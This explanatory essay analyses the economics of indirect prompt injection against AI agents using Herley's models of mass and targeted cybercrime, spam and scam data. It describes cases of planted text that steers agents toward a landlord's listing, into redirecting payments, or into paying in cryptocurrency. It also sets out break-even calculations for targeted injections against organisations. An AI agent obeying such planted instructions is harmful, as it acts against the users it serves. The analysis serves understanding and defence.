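# The economics of mass and targeted prompt injection against AI agents

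## Injected instructions, and the difference between mass and targeted attacks

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or other content, hoping the software will read and follow them. It is mainly a problem for AI agents, which read outside content and take actions for a user, such as answering mail, booking travel or changing computer code. An agent that follows planted instructions may send the user's bank statements to a stranger, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

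The concern here is indirect prompt injection, where the text comes from what OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking. People also use "prompt injection" for users' attempts to talk their own chatbot out of its rules.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on prompt injection has asked whether it can succeed under controlled conditions. Whether anybody tries it in practice, and on whom, depends largely on what an attack costs and what it brings in. Security researchers studied these questions for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) years before AI agents existed. Their central distinction, between attacking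 everybody and attacking chosen victims, is also the starting point for analyzing attacks on agents.

### Why a model can take text for an order

A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. When an agent works on a task, that sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any page the agent has opened. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process all of it, so the architecture has no hard boundary between text to obey and text only to read. David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writing that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

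Older software suffered from a similar confusion. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a fragment of a database command into an ordinary form, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from whatever the visitor typed, so the database never treats that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same repair does not work for language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

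Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but this is learned behavior, and a model may not always follow it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space and do not enforce a separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks can become, and designers can still limit what an agent has permission to do. An attacker who wants to make money cares about the success rate. Entrants in a public competition found at least one working attack against each of 13 leading models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, but attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others.

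*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that an injection can be present without succeeding. A page can carry planted instructions for years without any agent obeying them. Web scans can count these instructions, but experiments are needed to measure the success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instructions.

### From an apartment listing to a gain

OpenAI gives a mild example that involves no obvious criminal. A landlord advertising an apartment on a listings site adds to the advertisement some text meant for AI models, to get the apartment chosen regardless of the user's preferences. The landlord needs no account with the AI company and knows nothing about the people whose agents will read the advertisement.

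Later, a user asks an agent to find an apartment with certain features. The agent opens several listings, including this one, and the landlord's text enters the model's input alongside the user's criteria. The model may well ignore that text. If it does not, the agent recommends an apartment that suits the user less well than another would have. OpenAI's example ends there, but the landlord earns money only if the user trusts the recommendation, visits the apartment and signs a lease.

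Suppose, for illustration, that the agent obeys the injected text on one visit in a hundred, that one in ten of the users it misleads then rents the apartment, and that finding a tenant this way is worth $500 to the landlord. Each agent visit is then worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $500, or 50 cents, on average. If the text took $20 worth of time to write, the landlord breaks even after forty visits. The landlord's gains are limited because there is only one apartment to rent, while a seller of fake pills or worthless crypto tokens has no such limit.

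Attacks on agents that can make payments take fewer steps, because the attacker doesn't have to convince a human at the end. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' own agents, receive offers and send payments. When businesses planted instructions for the customers' agents, the weaker models redirected all their payments to those businesses, while the stronger ones mostly resisted. The customers and businesses were synthetic, so the results are evidence of how models behave but not of what a real business would earn. They still fit CyberScoop's observation in December 2025 that attackers who once had to persuade a person through content can now use it to try to command an agent that already has the power to act. Some products still require a person's approval;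 ChatGPT's agent, for instance, asks the user to confirm before it completes a purchase.

### Two cost curves

Showing that an attack works does little to establish how many people will face it. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, started from the fact that most internet users ignore most precautions yet escape regular harm, which is hard to explain in purely technical terms. Textbook advice is designed for an attacker who keeps trying one victim until something works. This cannot be the general case, because there are too many users for each to get that much attention. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third as many as the world's software developers, the two billion people online (Herley's figure) would outnumber them a thousand to one.

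Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, therefore sorted attacks by how their total cost C grows with N, the number of people attacked. In a mass attack, which he calls "scalable", doubling the number of people adds very little to the cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

In a targeted attack, his "non-scalable" kind, each victim takes separate effort and the cost grows in proportion:

C(N) ∝ N

In another example with invented numbers, a spammer spends $1,000 on addresses and equipment, and each message then costs a hundredth of a cent. One million messages cost $1,100 in total, and two million cost $1,200. A fraudster spends $50 worth of time studying each victim, which comes to $5,000 for a hundred victims and $10,000 for two hundred.

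However, the spammer's economies of scale weaken at high volumes. A hundred million messages cost $11,000, and two hundred million cost $21,000, which is nearly double. Once the per-message costs outweigh the fixed cost, the total grows roughly in proportion to volume. Herley explains in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the magazine version of his paper, that any cost that grows in proportion to the number of victims violates the first condition. This is why a tiny charge on every email has long appealed to people who want to stop spam. In practice, "mass attack" describes a range of volumes over which extra victims add almost nothing to the total cost.

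Within that range, an attacker's gains rise in proportion to the number of people attacked but costs do not, so "you attack everyone as often as possible", as Herley told a workshop in June 2010, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. But the paper he was presenting, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that attacks that take effort per victim reach orders of magnitude fewer people, and so must concentrate on people worth more than the average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example of what happens when they don't. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

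### Where the familiar attacks fall

Spam and the phishing sent through it are mass attacks. Spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person, is targeted, because the attacker has to learn enough about the victim to write a convincing message. Herley accepts that a well-researched message may succeed much more often than a generic one, but it is still non-scalable. Some schemes, such as the Nigerian advance-fee scam, start as bulk email and turn into slow individual work once someone replies and the scammer has to keep up the correspondence.

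Malvertising, which spreads malware or scams through paid online advertisements, is close to the mass end. The attacker makes the advertisement and the fake website only once, but advertising networks generally charge by the view or click, so part of the cost grows with the audience. That part is like the spammer's hundredth of a cent, but larger.

Watering-hole attacks are harder to classify as mass or targeted. The attacker compromises a website because a particular group, such as the members of one profession, visits it. Breaking in costs the same whether fifty people visit or fifty thousand, so the cost curve is that of a mass attack, but the attacker still selects the victims by choosing the site. An attacker can therefore target a group without paying for each member, provided its members visit the same site.

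This is probably the closest of the older cases to prompt injection on web pages, and SecurityWeek draws the comparison in 2026, with agents in place of human visitors. A planted text costs the same to write whether ten agents read it or ten thousand. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe an extreme version involving agents that trade shares. Their attacker posts false news instead of instructions, but the cost is likewise fixed, since one post reaches every agent that reads the feed. They add that such agents run under near-identical policies and so tend to react alike, unlike the recipients of a phishing email. The tests used simple trading agents and not a live market, so the idea that thousands of portfolios would move at once is an extrapolation. If it is right, success rates will vary more from one text to another against agents than against people, because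 each text will work on either a great many agents or hardly any.

Prompt injection by email can be a mass or a targeted attack. An attacker can send the same message to a million inboxes in case an agent is reading some of them, or can tailor one message to a particular company's staff and projects. Where an injection falls between mass and targeted depends on how the text reaches the agent and how much the attacker must learn about each victim beforehand.

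### What a profit-seeker has to get right

An attacker in search of money has three jobs, in Herley's account: to decide whom to attack, to attack successfully, and to monetise the result, that is, to turn access into money the attacker can keep. The whole business is worthwhile only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain and C the cost. The average runs over all attempts, including the failures. C covers everything, so it includes the cost of finding victims and of getting the money out as well as that of the attack itself.

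The inequality would hardly constrain attackers if automated attacks cost practically nothing, but Herley argues that no attack is truly free. If one were, attackers would direct it at every target all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. This seems right to me as far as it goes.

The cost of an attack is above zero, but how far above has to be measured. Defenders can also try to raise it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it hoped to make attacks on its browser agent "increasingly difficult and costly", a more modest aim than making them impossible.

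Security research has concentrated on how attackers break in. But they must first choose their victims, which is hard because nobody can tell from outside which ones will be profitable. A mass attacker avoids this problem by attacking everyone, but defenders and imitators can then easily notice the attack. A targeted attacker has to guess, and the losses from wrong guesses can wipe out the profit from right ones.

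A stolen bank password is hard to turn into money because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves usually get round this by using a money mule, a person (often an unwitting one) who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. A mule is good for one or two uses before the transactions start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does. An attacker who gets a password from an agent has the same difficulty, but one who gets an agent to pay in cryptocurrency avoids it because no bank can reverse the payment. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites that try to steer agents into such payments.

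### Attackers who do not want money

Herley rightly limits the profit rule to financial crime. Someone who wants secrets, disruption or amusement can often stop at the second job. The attackers who broke into the journalist Mat Honan's accounts spent several hours on it, wiped several devices and took no money. In April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion of value within three minutes, which was far out of proportion to the effort. Such attackers have budgets too, but an outsider cannot predict their targets by comparing costs with revenue.

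People plant instructions for AI agents for various reasons. Khodayari and colleagues found texts on the public web meant to disrupt AI systems, improve somebody's reputation, protect a site's content from AI companies or detect automated visitors. Some of these motives are indirectly financial, like the landlord's, and a site owner who wants to keep AI crawlers away is hardly an attacker in the ordinary sense.

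Criminals seem to have started using prompt injection later. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen significant adoption of it by attackers. By August 2026 criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). In October the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that carried both a lure for the human reader and instructions for the reader's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). A phisher who is already sending the email can add these instructions at almost no extra cost.

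The technology alone does not determine who plants instructions for AI agents, how many they plant, or which users they target. The answers may well differ between people who need to make a profit and people who do not, so evidence about pranksters and site owners is a poor guide to what thieves will do.

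## The Nigerian scam letter: why finding the right victim is costly

A Nigerian scam letter offers the reader a share of a hidden fortune, then asks for a fee to release it. Most people recognise the story at once, and by 2012 Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria". *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) cites a website that catalogs scam emails, where 51% of the messages named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. This is odd, because scammers make up the story and could just as easily claim to be writing from a country like Switzerland.

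Herley argues that a story most people laugh at helps the scammer by keeping those people from replying. Nearly all of the scammer's work comes after the reply, in correspondence and sometimes phone calls. A person who plays along for a month and then talks to a sensible relative has used up a month of that work and paid nothing. The few who reply despite the absurd story are much more likely to pay. Stupidity explains the letter less well, because the fraud takes a good deal of skill.

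Suppose, with invented numbers, that corresponding with each person who replies takes $50 worth of the scammer's time and that each victim who pays sends $2,000. A believable letter to a million people brings 1,000 replies and ten payments, so the scammer takes in $20,000 for $50,000 worth of time. An absurd letter to the same people brings 100 replies and six payments, so the scammer takes in $12,000 for $5,000 worth of time. The absurd letter misses four people who would have paid, but it is the only one that makes a profit.

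Herley did not see any scammer's accounts. His evidence is the count of letters, his own mail and the fit with a model, so scammers may just be copying letters that worked for somebody else. Copying is compatible with his explanation, since scammers will copy a profitable letter more often whether or not they know why it is profitable. Herley thought that attackers mostly find their best strategy by trial and error.

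### When it pays to attack everyone

In Herley's model, a share d of the population, called the density, consists of viable targets. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain of G, and attacking anyone else loses the cost C. A target is viable only if the attacker ends up with money that nobody can take back. Herley points out that attacking the world's richest people is not a sure path to wealth, even though their names are public.

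Attacking everyone brings in d · G − (1 − d) · C per person on average. This is above zero only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. An attacker who cannot meet this condition has to choose, and will make two kinds of mistake, attacking people who yield nothing (false positives) and passing over people who would have paid. Write tp for the share of viable targets attacked and fp for the share of non-viable ones attacked. The expected return from N people is then

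(d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C) · N

The attacker can raise tp only by accepting a higher fp, since going after less promising people brings in more of both kinds.

Herley considers an attacker who, shown one viable and one non-viable person, can tell which is which 90% of the time. A success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. When one person in ten is viable, the attacker profits most by attacking about 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest, and about 8.2% of the population become victims. When one in a hundred is viable, the most profitable plan reaches only 34% of the viable people, and 0.34% of the population become victims. The tenfold drop in the density of viable people cuts the number of victims 24-fold, although the attacker is just as skilled and earns as much from each success. At still lower densities, a tenfold drop can cut the number of victims a thousandfold.

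### How telling the traits must be

An attacker has to guess who is viable from traits that strangers can see, such as an address, a job or an employer. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* works out how closely such traits must go with viability. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that somebody with certain observed traits is viable is

P(viable | traits) = d · P(traits | viable) / [d · P(traits | viable) + (1 − d) · P(traits | non-viable)]

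If viable targets are rare, and the chance is still small after the attacker has looked at the traits, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first and 1 − d is close to 1. This leaves

P(viable | traits) ≈ d · P(traits | viable) / P(traits | non-viable)

The ratio on the right is how many times more common the traits are among viable targets than among everyone else. The whole expression is proportional to d, so the same traits become less useful as viable targets become rarer.

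Now let T be the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to come out ahead. If each attack takes $50 worth of work and each success brings in $1,000, one attack in 20 has to succeed, so T is 0.05. The chance above must be at least T, which means

P(traits | viable) / P(traits | non-viable) ≥ T/d

An attacker who goes after everyone with the traits attacks a share tp of the viable targets and a share fp of the others, so the condition can also be written as tp/fp ≥ T/d.

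In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed for the attacker to break even, so the success rate must be 500 times the share of viable people (T/d = 500). A population of a million contains 100 viable people. If half of them show the trait the attacker is looking for, there are 50 victims to find, and the attacker can make at most 1,000 attacks without losing money. No more than 950 of the other 999,900 people can then show the trait, which is about one in a thousand, and few facts about a stranger distinguish victims that well.

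For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5. Doctors reached that ratio after decades of work with millions of known cases. The attacker in the example needs a ratio more than thirty times higher and starts with hardly any known cases, because an attacker has to find victims to learn what they look like.

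One of Herley's illustrations overstates the difficulty. He writes that traits which give a 90% chance of finding a viable target at a density of 1 in 100 give only a 0.09% chance at 1 in 100,000. That figure comes from the approximate formula, which does not hold for a chance as high as 90%. The full theorem gives about 0.9%, which is still roughly a hundredfold drop.

Going after larger sums lowers T and makes the condition easier to meet, but few beginners could afford the failed attacks that come before the first success. If attacks cost $20 each and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before the first success, according to Herley's 2012 paper. After 500 failures, this attacker also cannot tell whether the plan is hopeless or they have just been unlucky. Someone with little money therefore needs a higher T than the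 payoff alone would require. A gang with savings can be more patient, so the rarest and richest targets probably attract established criminals.

The paper *Small World* shows that attackers who look for victims in the same population always extract less in total than one attacker would alone, because they keep targeting each other's victims. The loss grows as the density of victims falls.

### Wealth that strangers can see

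A targeted attack that makes a profit may still be a bad use of the attacker's time if the same money would earn more from bulk email. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes this comparison. Revenue is the number of people attacked (N), times the share who succumb (Y), times the average amount taken from each (V). With t for the targeted attacker and m for the mass attacker, and equal spending by both, the targeted attacker does at least as well only if

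Yₜ / Yₘ ≥ (Nₘ / Nₜ) · (Vₘ / Vₜ)

An attacker who spends time on each victim reaches far fewer people. Herley takes a spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800 and assumes that it broke even. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people, about 900,000 times fewer. Researching each victim improves the success rate, but by a much smaller factor. Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for one tailored to them, a 4.5-fold increase.

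Mass attackers could try to get the same improvement by personalising their bulk email. On these figures, that would pay only if it added no more than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each message. Hiring people to do it would cost more than that, though language models have since made personalising much cheaper.

A higher success rate alone cannot make up for reaching fewer people, so the targeted attacker needs victims who are worth far more than average. If the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people but the targeted attacker's victims are worth 1,000 times as much, a success rate ten times higher lets the targeted attacker steal as much. Targeting therefore works only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can identify them.

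Wealth is concentrated in a small share of people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* says that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. That figure looks too low, but the argument would still hold if the true figure were several times higher. Most people have below-average wealth, so a targeted attacker would lose money by spending an hour on any of them. Herley thinks this explains much of why people with terrible passwords come to no harm.

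The targeted attacker also has a reason to avoid whatever mass attackers steal. Automated theft increases the supply of stolen goods, which lowers their price. Hijacked home computers lost value as networks of them became common, and stolen bank passwords accumulated faster than anybody could empty the accounts. The mass attacker can respond to lower prices by launching more attacks, but the targeted attacker must still spend the same time researching each victim.

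### Why careless people escape

Dinei Florêncio and Herley argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attacker who goes after all internet users at once faces the sum of their efforts to protect themselves, because the attack has to be profitable on average. They concluded that internet users as a population are not "only as strong as the weakest link", as security advice often says of systems, although this is true of an office network where one employee's bad password lets an attacker into everything.

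To put invented figures on the dog's name example, suppose that it costs $1 to find out the name of a person's dog, and that one person in 1,000 uses it as the password to a bank account from which a thief could take $500. The thief would gain an average of 50 cents for each $1 spent, so the attack loses money. The careless person keeps the $500 despite the weak password, because the other 999 chose different ones and so made the search too expensive.

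Careless people are safe only while they are rare. If three people in 1,000 used their dogs' names, the average gain would be $1.50 and the attack would be profitable. Careless people also lose this protection if attackers can identify them cheaply, for instance because they post their dogs' names alongside their own names and those of their banks.

### Invoices and ransoms

Herley and Florêncio wrote these papers between 2010 and the mid-2010s. Two crimes that have become prominent since then, business email compromise and ransomware attacks on large organisations, allow a rough test of their argument. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier, often from a hacked mailbox, and tricks a company into paying the wrong account. Ransomware blocks access to a computer system until the owner pays.

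The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints from the public about internet crime. Total reported losses in 2025 were $20.9 billion. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
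| Advance-fee fraud | 7,762 | $156 million | $20,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

Business email compromise drew about an eighth as many complaints as phishing and spoofing but brought in about 110 times as much per complaint. This is consistent with criminals saving their labor for victims with a lot to lose. Companies routinely pay large invoices, so a single company can lose a lot. They also publish the names of their executives and often of their suppliers, so an outsider can see whom to impersonate.

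The crime also avoids part of the monetisation problem, because the company's own staff authorise the payment, whereas a thief with a stolen password has to move money against the account holder's will. Complainants reported that 86% of these payments went by bank transfer, which Herley had described as reversible. The FBI tries to freeze the money, which works best when victims complain quickly, so the criminal has to move it before the company notices.

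Herley had named email accounts as an example of low-value assets that are hard to turn into money. That may still be true of the average personal mailbox, but he underestimated what criminals could do with a finance department's mailbox. His own earlier argument about concentrated value explains this exception.

Ransomware is a weaker test. Herley mentioned it only briefly, as one way to make money from a home user without good backups. By 2025 the FBI ranked it among the most reported threats to critical infrastructure, and the most common variants affected manufacturing, healthcare and government most. Hospitals and factories are attractive targets because they badly need their files, which may be worthless to anyone else. The attacker can sell access back to them without needing a money mule.

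However, the official average of $9,000 seems too low to be the proceeds of attacks on large firms. The FBI warns that its total is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and because some organisations report no loss. The complaint figures can therefore be used to see whom ransomware hits, but not how well it pays.

Investment fraud, the most costly category, is closest to the Nigerian letter. Most of the losses ($7.2 billion) came from cryptocurrency schemes in which scammers make contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps, then spend a long time winning the victim's trust. As in the older fraud, the first contact takes little work and the rest of the scam takes much more. But according to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using victims of human trafficking as forced labor. In Herley's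 model, this coercion lowers C, so the organisations can spend time on many more people who will never pay.

Criminals have also found at least one trait, having paid a scammer before, that is much more common among viable targets than among other people. Herley suggested in 2012 that victims of the Nigerian scam might be more likely to fall for a later offer to recover their money. The FBI now lists these recovery scams among the things that happen to victims of investment fraud.

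These figures fit the argument that attackers put more labor into high-value targets, but they do not prove it. Complaints leave out failed attacks and what the criminals spent, so a large loss for the victim may not be a large profit for the attacker. The categories also overlap. A bulk phishing email may capture a password that another criminal later uses to redirect a company's invoice, and the whole loss then counts as business email compromise.

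### A tailored injection, with numbers

Herley's condition applies directly to an attacker who studies an organisation and writes a prompt injection for it. No published source gives the numbers, so the ones used here are assumed. Suppose that one organisation in 1,000 runs a suitable agent, and that one attack in 20 must pay off for the attacker to break even. T/d is then 0.05/0.001, or 50. Among 100,000 organisations, 100 are viable targets. If half of those have a trait the attacker can look for, attacking every organisation with that trait breaks even only if no more than about 1% of the others have it too.

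A ratio of 50 is much easier to reach than 500, but still more than three times a mammogram's. Knowing an organisation's industry would rarely be enough. A customer story on an AI company's website, or a job advertisement for somebody to run the agent, looks more promising.

Knowing which organisations run an agent may not be enough for the attacker, because a suitable agent has to meet several conditions at once. Suppose that one organisation in ten runs an agent, that one in ten of those agents both reads messages from strangers and can reach something worth stealing, and that one in ten of those would obey the injected text. Then only one organisation in 1,000 is a suitable target. Knowing for certain which organisations run an agent improves the odds tenfold, to one in 100, but the attacker needs one in 20. The agent's permissions and its resistance to injection matter just as much, and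 outsiders can seldom see either.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If agents spread until one organisation in 50 is viable, T/d drops to 2.5, and knowing an organisation's industry might be enough. If a success brings in $123,000, the average reported loss from business email compromise, and an attempt costs $50, only about one attack in 2,500 has to succeed for the attacker to break even. A patient attacker could profitably try every organisation on the list, even at the original density of one in 1,000.

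Herley found that the number of victims falls faster than the density of viable people, so it also rises faster when density increases. In his example, a tenfold increase in density, from one viable person in 100 to one in ten, multiplied the number of victims by 24. This suggests that successful targeted injections will increase faster than the number of suitable agents, at least while those agents are rare. This assumes that developers do not make agents much harder to fool in the meantime.

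### When a wrong victim costs nothing

In the Nigerian scam, the attacker spends labor on every wrong victim who replies. The comparison with prompt injection fails here, because an agent that obeys an injected text can carry out the whole theft itself, by finding and sending a document or by making a payment. If the agent ignores the text, no correspondence follows, and the attacker may never hear about the attempt.

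Herley's 2012 paper briefly considers attacks that cost nothing. He says they are easily profitable as long as some viable victims exist, so there is little point in holding back, and he gives spam as the nearest example. Suppose that reaching one more agent costs a hundredth of a cent and that a success brings in $50. Attacking everyone then pays as soon as one agent in 500,000 is viable. The attacker does not need to choose victims when T/d is below 1. At a density of one in 1,000, it is 0.002, compared with 50 for the tailored attack.

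Someone who plants text for agents also has no reason to tell an absurd story. The scammer tells one so that most people will delete the letter, but the attacker has no need to discourage any agent. Injected texts meant for profit should therefore be written to work on as many agents as possible, though this conclusion isn't in any of Herley's papers. Products that ask the user to approve a payment are a partial exception, because the request must also look reasonable to a person.

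Agents may also be easier targets than people. Herley calculated that the number of victims falls 17-fold when the same viable targets are divided among 20 different weaknesses, each needing its own attack. One person falls for a romance scam and another for a fake invoice, but agents built on the same model tend to react alike.

Some of the attacker's costs only move to a later stage. If an injection makes 10,000 agents forward their users' files, a person or program still has to sort through them, and most will be worthless. An attacker who steals bank passwords still needs mules to move the money. Herley's condition therefore applies least when the agent itself completes an irreversible payment, and most when it only hands over information that the attacker must then sell.

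A mass attacker also risks being noticed. Each agent that reads an injected text gives developers another chance to find it and train against it, so a wrong victim may shorten the text's useful life even if it takes no labor. How much this matters depends on how expensive it is to replace a working text.

Herley proposed creating phantom targets, such as online bank accounts that exist only to waste a thief's effort, and noted that people who answer scam emails for fun already make the scam less profitable. A decoy agent, by contrast, would waste almost none of an injector's effort, but it could still be useful because it would give defenders a copy of the injected text.

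Users of careless agents lose the most when the cost of trying each person falls. When finding a dog's name cost $1, the average gain of 50 cents per person didn't cover the cost, so the 999 people with better passwords protected the one without. If trying each person costs a hundredth of a cent, the same average gain is 5,000 times the cost, and the 999 cautious people protect only themselves.

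## The Storm botnet: what mass spam and phishing earn, and whom they reach

Herley's mass attacker can profit even if very few attempts succeed, but how few depends on figures that criminals do not publish. Some of the best figures come from Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control without the owners' knowledge) that was sending large amounts of spam in 2008. Joshua Corman of IBM claimed that Storm's spam alone earned "millions and millions of dollars every day", but outsiders could not check this because nobody had measured how many messages it takes to make one sale.

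Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured what spam earns by joining the Storm botnet. Storm's operators sent their orders through a layer of infected machines, called proxies, to the machines that sent the mail. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and edited the orders passing through them so that links in the spam led to the researchers' copies of Storm's websites. One copy was a pharmacy where visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error page at checkout. The other offered "postcard software", but replaced the malware on Storm's real site with a harmless program that reported back when somebody ran it. Nobody received extra spam, since Storm would have sent the same messages through other proxies.

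### One sale in twelve million messages

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, and the main postcard campaign for a week in March.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard malware |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

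Mail servers rejected about three-quarters of the messages, and spam filters caught most of the rest. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about seven pharmacy messages in 100,000 into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. The pharmacy made one sale for every 12.4 million messages, while the postcard spam infected one computer for every 265,000. A postcard message was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to infect a computer as a pharmacy message was to produce a sale.

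The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled 1.5% of Storm, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign at about $7,000 a day and, if it ran without a break, $3.5 million a year. They called this extrapolation dangerous, and they had to assume that everyone who reached the checkout would have paid. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the figure by a third or more, but an error of that size would not bring the total near millions of dollars a day.

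Whether the campaign was profitable depends on who ran it. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 to send this campaign and taken in a tenth of that. Pharmacies also typically kept about half of each sale. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy for themselves. They found that email addresses stolen from infected computers were used in both the pharmacy and the malware mailings, but not in Storm's smaller campaigns, which may have been work for paying customers. If so, the main cost was the labor of writing and maintaining the botnet's software, which they put at two or three good programmers.

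Herley used this campaign in comparing mass and targeted attackers, and assumed that it broke even. At the retail price of spam, the campaign would have lost about 90% of the money spent on it. Mass attacks may be cheap per message, but at this yield only someone who already owned the means of sending could make a profit.

### The size of the trade

Storm was one botnet advertising for one pharmacy business. Most spammers work for companies called affiliate programs, which supply the online shop, take the payments and ship the goods. The spammer gets a commission of 30–50% on each sale. Three years later, in *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues found a way to count these companies' orders. The shops numbered orders in sequence, so a researcher who bought something on Monday and again on Friday could subtract one order number from the other to see how many orders had come in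 between.

Seven pharmacy programs received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software received more than 37,000. These are upper limits, because the shops assigned order numbers before checking that the customer's card worked. The researchers multiplied the orders by estimated average prices and got monthly revenues from about $200,000 for the smallest program to $2.4 million for the largest. Leaked accounts for one program, Rx-Promotion, showed $609,000 of revenue in 27 days, or about $58 per order, compared with the researchers' estimate of $57. After refunds, card processing and spammers' commissions, 44% of that revenue was left to cover the drugs, the running costs and any profit.

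Kanich and colleagues estimated that the spam-advertised pharmacy market brought in many tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than the world spent on anti-spam technology. Email spam earned only part of that revenue, because some came from other advertising, such as manipulated search results.

The money came from a small part of the audience. Server records from one program, EvaPharmacy, showed visitors from 229 countries and territories, but visitors from the United States and Canada added 80% of the items put in carts. Visitors from the Philippines slightly outnumbered those from the United Kingdom but added less than a third as many items.

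### Why the payment was the weak point

Also in 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the step at which spammers would be easiest to stop. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and sorted those selling drugs, fake luxury goods or software into 45 affiliate programs. They then tried to buy something from each major program. Of 120 attempts, 76 reached card authorization, and the records showed which bank collected the money for the seller.

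Only 13 banks appeared in those records. Weighted by spam volume, three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, and one, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%.

Intervening at a step that few companies control may achieve little if spammers can easily replace what they lose. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but a spammer who lost an address could buy another for less than $12. Hijacked computers in Western countries cost about $200 per thousand. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and the fastest providers held back some of the seller's money as security.

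Blocking messages put much less pressure on the business than blocking card payments did. If a filter stops nine out of ten messages that used to get through, the owner of a botnet can send ten times as many at little extra cost. Filters had already pushed spammers to send more. A shop that cannot take cards earns nothing, even from messages that people have read and clicked on.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to pay for certain kinds of goods when the seller's bank was on a list of those serving spammers. Researchers could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than a shop could open a new account. The proposal had a precedent in the limits on card payments to gambling sites, but the team expected political resistance, and selling the goods may have been legal where the sellers' banks were. The team kept buying for four more months, during which many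 programs changed banks but only one bank was new to the list. This supports the view that willing banks were scarce, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen under a refusal, when shops would offer more for an account.

### Passwords without mules

Unlike the pharmacy, whose customers wanted to pay, a thief with a stolen bank password has to take money from someone who will ask for it back. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, start from Regulation E, a US rule that guarantees consumers their money back in such cases.

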